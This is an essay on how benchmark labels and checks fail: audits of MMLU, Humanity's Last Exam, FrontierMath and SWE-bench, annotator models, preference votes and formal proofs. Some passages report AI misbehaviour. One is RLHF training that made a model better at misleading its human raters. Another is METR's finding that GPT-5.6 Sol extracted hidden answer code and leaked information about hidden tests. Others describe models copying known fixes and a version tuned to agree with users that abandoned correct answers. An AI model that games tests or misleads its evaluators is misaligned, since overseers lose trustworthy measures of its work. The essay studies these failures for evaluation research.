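### How auditors overrule a label

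MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, was for years the standard test of a model's general knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 of its questions by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some questions had a wrong reference answer, while others had no right option, several right options or unclear wording. The annotators proposed corrections and noted each question's likely source where they could find it, so they often overruled a label by checking the text it was copied from.

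Newer benchmarks have harder questions, which are also harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions collected from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

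The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Ríos also blames how the organisers selected questions. The calculation above shows why searching for questions that models fail would collect false labels.

A published paper is usually a better authority than an answer someone reviewed in a few minutes, especially if the paper reports an experiment. But the auditors only read the papers and didn't repeat the experiments. They also had to decide whether a paper contradicted an answer, and others might decide differently. The exam's organisers later did their own check and put the error rate at about 18%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since checked and revised the exam again in *HLE-Verified*.

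In mathematics, an auditor can overrule a label by reworking the problem, without relying on a published authority. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. On 12 June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced the resulting new version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

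The 42% includes problems with errors in their wording or in the procedure for evaluating answers, so it isn't the share of false reference answers. Still, if correct solutions had been marked wrong on half of the faulty problems, a model that solved every problem would have scored 79%.

The experts who wrote these problems knew far more mathematics than most benchmark writers. Their errors probably lasted because few people could spend hours checking each problem. An AI system that flags a suspicious answer saves much of that work, and a mathematician can check the system's argument herself instead of trusting it.

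### What false labels do to a score

Suppose a test consists of true-or-false items. A model is right about a share *a* of them, and a share *l* of the labels are right. The model gets a point if it and the label are both right. It also gets a point if both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must match. If the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, then

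score = *al* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *l*).

For a model that is right 95% of the time and labels that are right 90% of the time, this gives a score of 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The model's apparent error rate is therefore 14%, almost three times its true rate of 5%. On questions with many possible answers, two independent mistakes rarely match, so the second term nearly disappears and the score is close to 0.855.

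Independent errors shrink the differences between models but leave their order unchanged, as long as more than half of the labels are right. With labels that are 90% right, each additional point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score, so two models that are ten points apart appear to be eight points apart. An evaluator who knows *l* can even recover the true accuracy:

*a* = (score + *l* − 1) / (2*l* − 1) = 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95.

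This is consistent with Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

The reassuring result depends on independence. Let *q* be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *a* − *q*) + (1 − *l* − *q*) of the items. Subtracting this from 1 gives

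score = *a* + *l* − 1 + 2*q*.

If 90% of the labels are right, a model that copies them has a *q* of 0.1 and scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time can score anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of its mistakes the labellers share.

A score higher than the share of correct labels is a warning sign. If only 90% of the labels are right, a model that scores 97% must have matched false labels on at least 7% of the items. Similarly, if 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam really are false, a model that scored above 71% on them would have had to reproduce some of the false ones, either because it had made the same mistakes or because it had seen the answer key. The evaluator can't detect this from the score alone. She also needs an estimate of *l* from an audit.

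Models pick up people's mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested for this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because a larger model reproduces its training text more faithfully, including the misconceptions.

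For TruthfulQA, Lin and her colleagues counted an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world, and they backed their reference answers with sources such as Wikipedia. So their labels also came from text, but its writers had looked into the question. Haas and colleagues now list TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that no longer distinguish leading models because they have become too easy.

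### Whether "constructed" means "not objective"

An audit assumes that some labels are right and others wrong. In *Position*, Charlotte Högberg, Ericka Johnson and Kiri Wagstaff question whether any set of labels simply records the facts. They describe the process of making a ground truth as "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective", because people have to decide where and when to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who applies them.

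Their best examples show that even measurements depend on such decisions. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier image of the place without it and a later one with it. They didn't have early images of every place, so they probably labelled some fresh craters as not fresh.

Another team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When the team merged the labels into 5 broader kinds and trained a new model, it was right 92% of the time. Högberg and her co-authors say that neither set of labels is the right one until we know what it is for. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover might need all 14 kinds, or only 5 but with fewer mistakes.

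The third example is a well-known dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The labels came from a field guide that listed the edibility of some mushrooms as unknown. Whoever made the dataset labeled these poisonous, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were.

These examples show that the labels could have been different, but it is less clear that this makes them subjective. The paper's claim that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably got the wrong label makes sense only if a crater has an age regardless of what images anyone has taken. The same reasoning applies to its question about whether the decision to label mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous" introduced errors, because each mushroom is either safe to eat or not, whatever its label.

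The two maps of Mars differ because they sort the ground into different categories. A pixel can belong both to one of the 14 kinds and to the broader kind that includes it, just as a robin is also a bird. Although the team chose the categories, the ground at each point determined which ones applied. Carnap made much the same distinction when he said that the answer to a question depends partly on the concepts used to ask it.

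"Objective" can mean that no human decision went into a label, or that the label is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. The paper shows that no label is objective in the first sense. Even a thermometer reading depends on where someone put the thermometer. But a label that involved human decisions can still be objective in the second sense, so "constructed" doesn't imply "subjective" without a further premise, such as that the label maker's opinion determines the correct answer as well as the question.

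Högberg and her co-authors consider the objection that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts, and reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but two different datasets can both represent the facts, and if they contradict each other on the same question, at least one is wrong. They also point out that radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, about whether a scan shows a malignant tumour. This is a good reason to distrust a single radiologist's label, but it doesn't make whether the tumour is malignant a matter of opinion. The step from "constructed" to "subjective" is more plausible for labels such as "offensive", where annotators may disagree without anyone being mistaken.

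This criticism doesn't affect the paper's practical advice, which depends only on the first sense. The paper advises dataset makers to document their choices and build alternative versions of their datasets to see whether their results change. In one of its examples, researchers trained models on public MRI data without knowing how others had processed it. The processing had made the task artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

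A benchmark can mislead an evaluator about what it measures even if all its labels are true. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and uncontested definition of it. If an evaluator concludes from a score on perfectly labelled chess puzzles that a model reasons well in general, correcting labels won't fix her mistake.

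### Auditing the labels before scoring the model

Most benchmarks treat a disagreement between model and label as the model's mistake. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, designed a procedure that first asks which of the two is wrong. They call it **audit-then-score**, and they tried it on "deep research reports", the long documents that some AI systems write after searching the web. The task is to say whether the scientific literature supports a sentence from such a report, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. The procedure has four steps:

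1. Experts label each claim and write down their reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, called the challenger, judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another model, compares the challenger's reasons with the stored ones. If the challenger's are stronger, the auditor changes the label.
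4. The changed labels form the next version of the benchmark, and the evaluator scores the challenger against that.

To find out whether the labels were improving, the researchers used some claims whose answers they already knew. They made most of these by adding a mistake to a real sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The researchers hid these claims among the others and gave them to specialists with doctoral-level training, who worked on reports in their own fields.

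Working alone, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims in the test set. The mix of claims was unusual, since 120 of them contained an added mistake. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right 84% of the time, provided that "contradicted" and "inconclusive" both counted as rejections. The specialists got 56 claims wrong and only 23 claims were sound, so at least 33 of their errors must have been false claims that they accepted.

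Only 27% of the ordinary claims lacked support. If the specialists accepted every sound claim, their 60.8% score implies that they caught about 53% of the added mistakes. At that rate, they would have judged about 87% of the claims correctly in a set where 27% lacked support. The 60.8% score is good evidence that experts overlook plausible mistakes, but it is a poor estimate of how many expert labels are wrong.

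Over three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger challenger, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The number of claims experts had to deal with fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

In the first audit, the challenger was right about 40 of the 56 claims that the specialists had got wrong, and they changed their minds about 32 of those, which accounts for the improvement. The challenger was wrong about 23 of the claims they had got right, and it misled them on 4 of those. This suggests that they were weighing the evidence and not just deferring to the model. Comparing two arguments is probably easier than finding all the relevant papers oneself.

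For the other 16 claims, the specialists and the challenger were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of these errors. They are an example of *q* from the formula above, since a procedure that starts from disagreement is unlikely to find mistakes that both sides share. In later rounds, stronger challengers corrected more labels because they knew or found things that the earlier challenger did not.

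Auditing only disagreements can also overstate the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested their fact-checking system on an older benchmark, SciFact, where it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After they examined the disagreements and decided which were due to errors in the benchmark, they estimated the system's accuracy at 94.7%. Many of those labels may well have been wrong. But this kind of check can only raise the estimate, because it misses items where the system and the label are both wrong. An evaluator could correct for this by also auditing a random sample of the agreements.

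### Whether revised labels approach the facts

The hidden claims provide some evidence that audit-then-score does more than increase agreement between experts and models. The researchers knew that a sentence was false because they had put the mistake there and checked it, so the later rounds didn't decide what counted as correct. The auditors' accuracy on these claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%, and there would have been no reason to expect that rise if they had merely been converging on the challenger's opinions.

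This evidence is limited because mistakes that people insert may be easier to spot than those that models make on their own. Huang and colleagues also plan to leave most future audits to models, and they warn that repeated revisions could gradually fit the benchmark to those models' reasoning style and search habits. They will therefore ask experts to audit the labels again when more than 5% of the labels have changed. The hidden claims would reveal a mistake shared by the models only if it affected claims of that kind.

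The title of Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a short account of the method for general readers, describes labels well, since they change from one version to the next. But auditing can improve a label, rather than just change it, only if the label can be right or wrong about something that the auditing doesn't change.

Repeated audits can bring these labels closer to the best reading of the scientific literature, and closer to the facts wherever the published evidence is good. Huang and colleagues compare their systems to expert reviewers of the literature, who can't run experiments when published evidence is missing or conflicting. An auditor in 1860 who compared the written arguments for and against the planet Vulcan might reasonably have accepted Leverrier's argument that it existed. Astronomers had to keep looking for the planet to find out that it wasn't there.

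## Claims that human judgement settles

For some claims, what people decide or feel is the reality. Leverrier became director of the Paris Observatory in 1854 because the French government appointed him. For planets and mountains, reality is separate from people's opinions, so a vote among astronomers could not have put a planet between Mercury and the Sun.

### Three kinds of fact

Some facts, such as the height of Mont Blanc, don't depend on what anyone thinks. Annotators who copy a misprinted height are wrong, however many of them there are.

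Institutions create other facts. Leverrier was director of the observatory in 1860 because the government had appointed him and hadn't yet dismissed him. The post wouldn't exist if nobody recognised the government's authority to fill it, but who held it doesn't depend on the annotator. If she remembers his predecessor, François Arago, and gives that name for 1860, she is wrong, however many others make the same mistake.

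A decree of appointment makes someone director, whereas the surveyors' announcement only reports a height that the ice already had. An evaluator who reads the decree has to trust that it is genuine, but she has found what makes the claim that this person is director true, not just someone's opinion about it.

Other facts are about how people respond, such as whether a newspaper's readers find a remark offensive. If 70 out of 100 readers take offence, an annotator who didn't mind the remark and labels it "inoffensive to most readers" is wrong, because the claim is about all the readers and her reaction is only one.

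An annotator may not even be a good guide to her own reaction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one who gave the same short chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. At most one of those scores can express a settled opinion of the greeting, and probably none does.

"Offensive" can also mean that people have good reason to take offence. A majority could be mistaken about that, so a survey of reactions wouldn't settle it. An evaluator has to decide which meaning she is testing before she collects labels.

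### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators who give different heights for the same mountain cannot both be right, but perhaps neither is wrong when they react differently to a joke.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*<sub>*ijt*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *σ*<sub>*ijt*</sub>.

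Here *μ* is the true label and the other terms are sources of error. The item may be difficult or ambiguous (*β*). For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't specify whether the bird or the cage can talk. The annotator may have lasting tendencies (*ρ*). Someone without medical training, for instance, may always reject the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. The annotator may also be tired or distracted (*σ*), and mark it false that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, despite knowing better.

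Asking the same people again helps to identify careless mistakes, because those tend not to recur, but it doesn't separate lasting mistakes from lasting differences between people. An annotator who mistakenly rejects the vitamin claim every time leaves the same pattern in the data as one who takes offence at the same joke every time, even though the second has made no mistake.

Chew and colleagues therefore add a version of the model in which each annotator can have her own true label, and a way to assess which version suits a task better. This comparison helps in choosing a statistical method, but it can't establish on its own that a question has several right answers, because a group of annotators who shared a false belief could produce the same pattern of labels.

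When annotators disagree, an evaluator should correct the label if the disagreement comes from a mistake, rewrite the question if it comes from ambiguity, and keep both answers if people really do respond differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences among chatbot answers, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

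Discarding less common answers can produce strange labels. In 2020, a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon released GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged with 28 categories of emotion. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski discusses the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave it five different sets of tags. Three of them didn't choose "approval", but the rule for combining their answers left it as the only label because no other tag appeared more than once.

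A model trained on the combined labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. This doesn't show that it understood emotions better than most people, because it could learn the rule for combining labels from thousands of examples. It is also unclear whether the label describes how readers take the comment, in which case all five annotators may be right, or what the writer felt, in which case all five may be wrong.

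### Weighing annotators by their accuracy

When a question has one right answer, an evaluator can often do better than counting votes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model assumes that each item has a single true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a **confusion matrix**, a table of how likely she is to give each answer for each true label. For instance, she might recognise 90% of spam messages but mark 20% of genuine messages as spam. The model also assumes that, given the true label, annotators' answers are independent of one another.

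*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for how bored or engaged people look, used the method in these steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a fixed number of rounds is over.

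In the third step, the probability of a label is proportional to how common that label is, multiplied by the probability that each annotator would have given her answer if the label were true. Suppose that three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is true, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The most accurate annotator says yes and the others say no. The odds for yes are then

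(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.036 = 4.

So "yes" has a probability of 80%, although "no" won the vote by two to one. When the method next estimates the error rates, it counts this item as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no".

The example assumes the annotators' accuracies are known. In practice, the method usually has to estimate them from how well the annotators agree with one another, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If every annotator believes that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they will all label that claim true. Their answers will look the same as if the claim were true, so no calculation on them can reveal the mistake.

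Errors that only some annotators share can do more damage. Suppose that two annotators copy their yes-or-no answers from the same website, which is right 80% of the time, while a third works independently and is right 95% of the time. The copiers always agree with each other, and the third agrees with them on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the items. If yes and no are equally common and everyone's errors fall equally on both, the best-fitting estimates of accuracy are 100% for the copiers and 77% for the third annotator. The method would then choose the website's answer every time the third annotator disagreed with it.

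The evaluator could discover this by mixing in some questions whose answers she knows independently, as the DeepFact researchers did with their hidden claims.

### Predicting the whole range of responses

The Dawid–Skene method is a poor choice for labelling a remark that offends 40% of readers. It assumes that the remark has one true label, so it would tend to count the minority as inaccurate.

Evaluators can instead ask a model to predict how the responses divide. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in several Arabic dialects, describes evaluations that score such predictions by Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 40% of readers take offence and the model predicts 50%, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the model just answers "not offensive", the distance is 0.8, although that answer would be marked correct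 against a majority label.

A majority label can also depend heavily on who happened to answer. If 40% of readers would take offence, a random panel of five will have an offended majority about 32% of the time. A larger panel helps, but the evaluator must also say which readers she means, because people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive. "About 40% of this newspaper's subscribers would find the remark offensive" is a factual claim, and she can test it by asking more subscribers.

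Some researchers want to preserve disagreement in less subjective tasks too. One objection is that this gives up on finding the right answer when there is one. As the columnist Marilyn vos Savant put it, "math answers aren't determined by votes" (quoted by Kucharski).

The objection is hard to answer when most people get a question wrong. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and tested them on 90 students. Only 19% correctly answered a question about a canoe. A model that predicted the students' answers perfectly would give the wrong option a probability of 81%, which describes the students accurately but is wrong about the canoe.

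Sometimes people's differing answers do lead to the truth. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that hundreds of people at a livestock competition had guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the actual weight of 1,198. But it took weighing the ox to show how accurate the average was, and the ox's weight did not depend on the guesses.

The distribution of people's responses is the right target when the claim is about those responses. For a claim about a canoe or an ox, an even split among informed people may still be a sign that the question is unclear or the reference answer is wrong. The evaluator should check both, but she shouldn't reward a model for being evenly split as well.

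### What a preference vote is evidence of

Developers often show people two answers from a model and ask which is better. Public websites called arenas do this on a large scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It notes that the resulting rankings measure what people prefer and don't directly measure factual accuracy.

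A vote is direct evidence that someone preferred one answer when she voted, but even this preference may not be very stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps, and many defended an answer they had just rejected. Some may have noticed a swap and said nothing, or trusted the page over their memory, so this doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

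Votes are weaker evidence of truth because people also vote for qualities other than truth. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that people prefer answers that agree with them, and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 rated conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, so her vote would have been much better evidence.

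People can rate a less accurate model more highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, and the version told to agree with the user 8.7%. In a separate study, people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On average, they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the agreeable one 4.47. These people weren't choosing between true and false answers, and they may have disliked the accurate version's manner. Still, a developer who relied on their ratings would have picked the version that gave up correct answers most easily.

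Even when people are asked directly whether an answer is correct and paid to be right, their judgements are unreliable if they can't check the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy figures). One person's acceptance therefore raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only about 1.1.

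When people saw an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 75% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. The paper calls such explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh, since acceptance rose more for correct answers, though the groups were small. Showing arguments on both sides worked best. People then accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.4.

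### Training a model on approval

Votes become less reliable as evidence when developers train a model to win them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

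The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The readers could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. Another 10 people, all students who could program in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared the readers' verdicts with answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the students' verdicts with the results of a much larger set of program tests.

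The table gives the share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after the model's training.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | General preference votes from an arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval of the model rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while its accuracy hardly changed. In the first of the three settings, the readers' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model had become better at making coherent arguments and at inventing evidence that sounded relevant. Its faulty programs had become harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote.

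Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what the experiment shows. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

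They restored the missing text in the setting that used arena votes and repeated the training with a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, although they found that many of the programming problems had also been cut short.

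Their criticism makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to do so. The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people with the passage in front of them approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. Before that training, people had already approved more than 40% of its wrong answers.

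People can learn to trust such answers less, but they need to find out when they were wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss a series of questions with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the reliable one did so no more often.

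## Checks by running code, proving, measuring and waiting

In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned to distrust the bad assistant only when someone told them the right answers. With an outcome check, an evaluator can find out for herself whether a model is right, by running a program it wrote or waiting a day to check its forecast of tomorrow's weather. But people still have to design the check, and a badly designed one can fail a true claim or pass a false one, just as a bad label can.

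### Running a project's tests

Since 2023, researchers have used a benchmark called SWE-bench to measure how well models repair software. Its problems come from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. In each case someone had reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a programmer had changed the code and supplied tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark reuses this material:

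1. The model gets the original report and the code as it was before the programmer's fix. It doesn't get the tests.
2. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. A computer applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it.
4. The computer also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to find out whether the patch has broken anything else.
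5. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

A patch is judged by how the patched code behaves, so a well-argued explanation doesn't help if the code crashes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, many readers approved wrong answers that came with good arguments.

But the people who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it. For example, a user of pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the types of variables. The programmer's solution included a new function named "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the user's request, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before the tests have checked anything.

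Tests can also cover more than the model was asked to do. In the algebra library SymPy, one change fixed three bugs, but the benchmark describes only the last. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### The problems that models kept failing

OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 of these problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

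OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed count also includes faults in the problem descriptions. The tests required unspecified details in 35.5% of the 138, as in the pylint case, and checked for extra features in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The rate applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 362 problems outside the audit were ones whose tests o3 had consistently passed, so those tests can't often reject correct patches. Looking for faults among the problems that models fail will turn up many, just as searching for hard questions collects false labels. It will miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

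If nobody could fairly pass the 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room to improve fairly. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from the release notes. Its patch passed the tests, but partly because the model had already learned what the real programmers had done.

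OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

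This time the audit did find lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so for only 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the problems that had passed the filter, so there may be more lenient tests.

The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten of the 80.3 points must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others may have been incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were too lenient. Models could also have found existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped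 SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

Even good tests cover only a sample of what a program might do. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to try. If the tests pass, the evaluator knows that the program worked on the inputs tested. How well that supports a claim that the program works in general depends on how well the test writer chose those inputs.

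### One set of runs and three scores

Suppose that the tests are sound and the model passes them by cheating. The evaluator then has to decide what the pass is worth.

The research group METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it doesn't necessarily work for two hours itself.

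In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

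| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates use the same recorded runs, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the work, but a model may cheat on a task it could solve. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

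METR's standard method seems the most sensible way to measure how much honest work the model can be relied on to finish. Measuring what the model could do if it tried would require tasks on which cheating is impossible. METR adds that the instructions a model receives may affect how often it cheats.

People decided what counts as success here, much as surveyors decided to include the snow in Mont Blanc's height. But whether the model had extracted the hidden code was a matter of fact, which METR had to establish by examining what the model did.

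### What Lean checks

A proof can cover every case at once, which no set of tests can do. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, but a finished proof can't contain "sorry" or any axioms added just for that proof.

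Lean's kernel checks a proof by computation, so the verdict doesn't depend on how clever or plausible the proof looks. But a person or a model first has to write the formal statement, and Lean can't check whether that statement matches the intended claim.

Even when Lean works perfectly, it won't check the intended claim if someone writes that claim incorrectly. Mathematicians have known for centuries that the sum of two positive whole-number cubes is never a cube. Suppose someone wrongly believes that there are positive whole numbers with *a*<sup>3</sup> + *b*<sup>3</sup> = *c*<sup>3</sup> and wants to prove it in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. If she writes that there are such natural numbers and forgets to add "positive", Lean will accept a proof, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>, and she will think that her false claim has been confirmed. If a colleague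 makes the same slip when writing that there are no such numbers, he will never find a proof, although the claim he has in mind is true.

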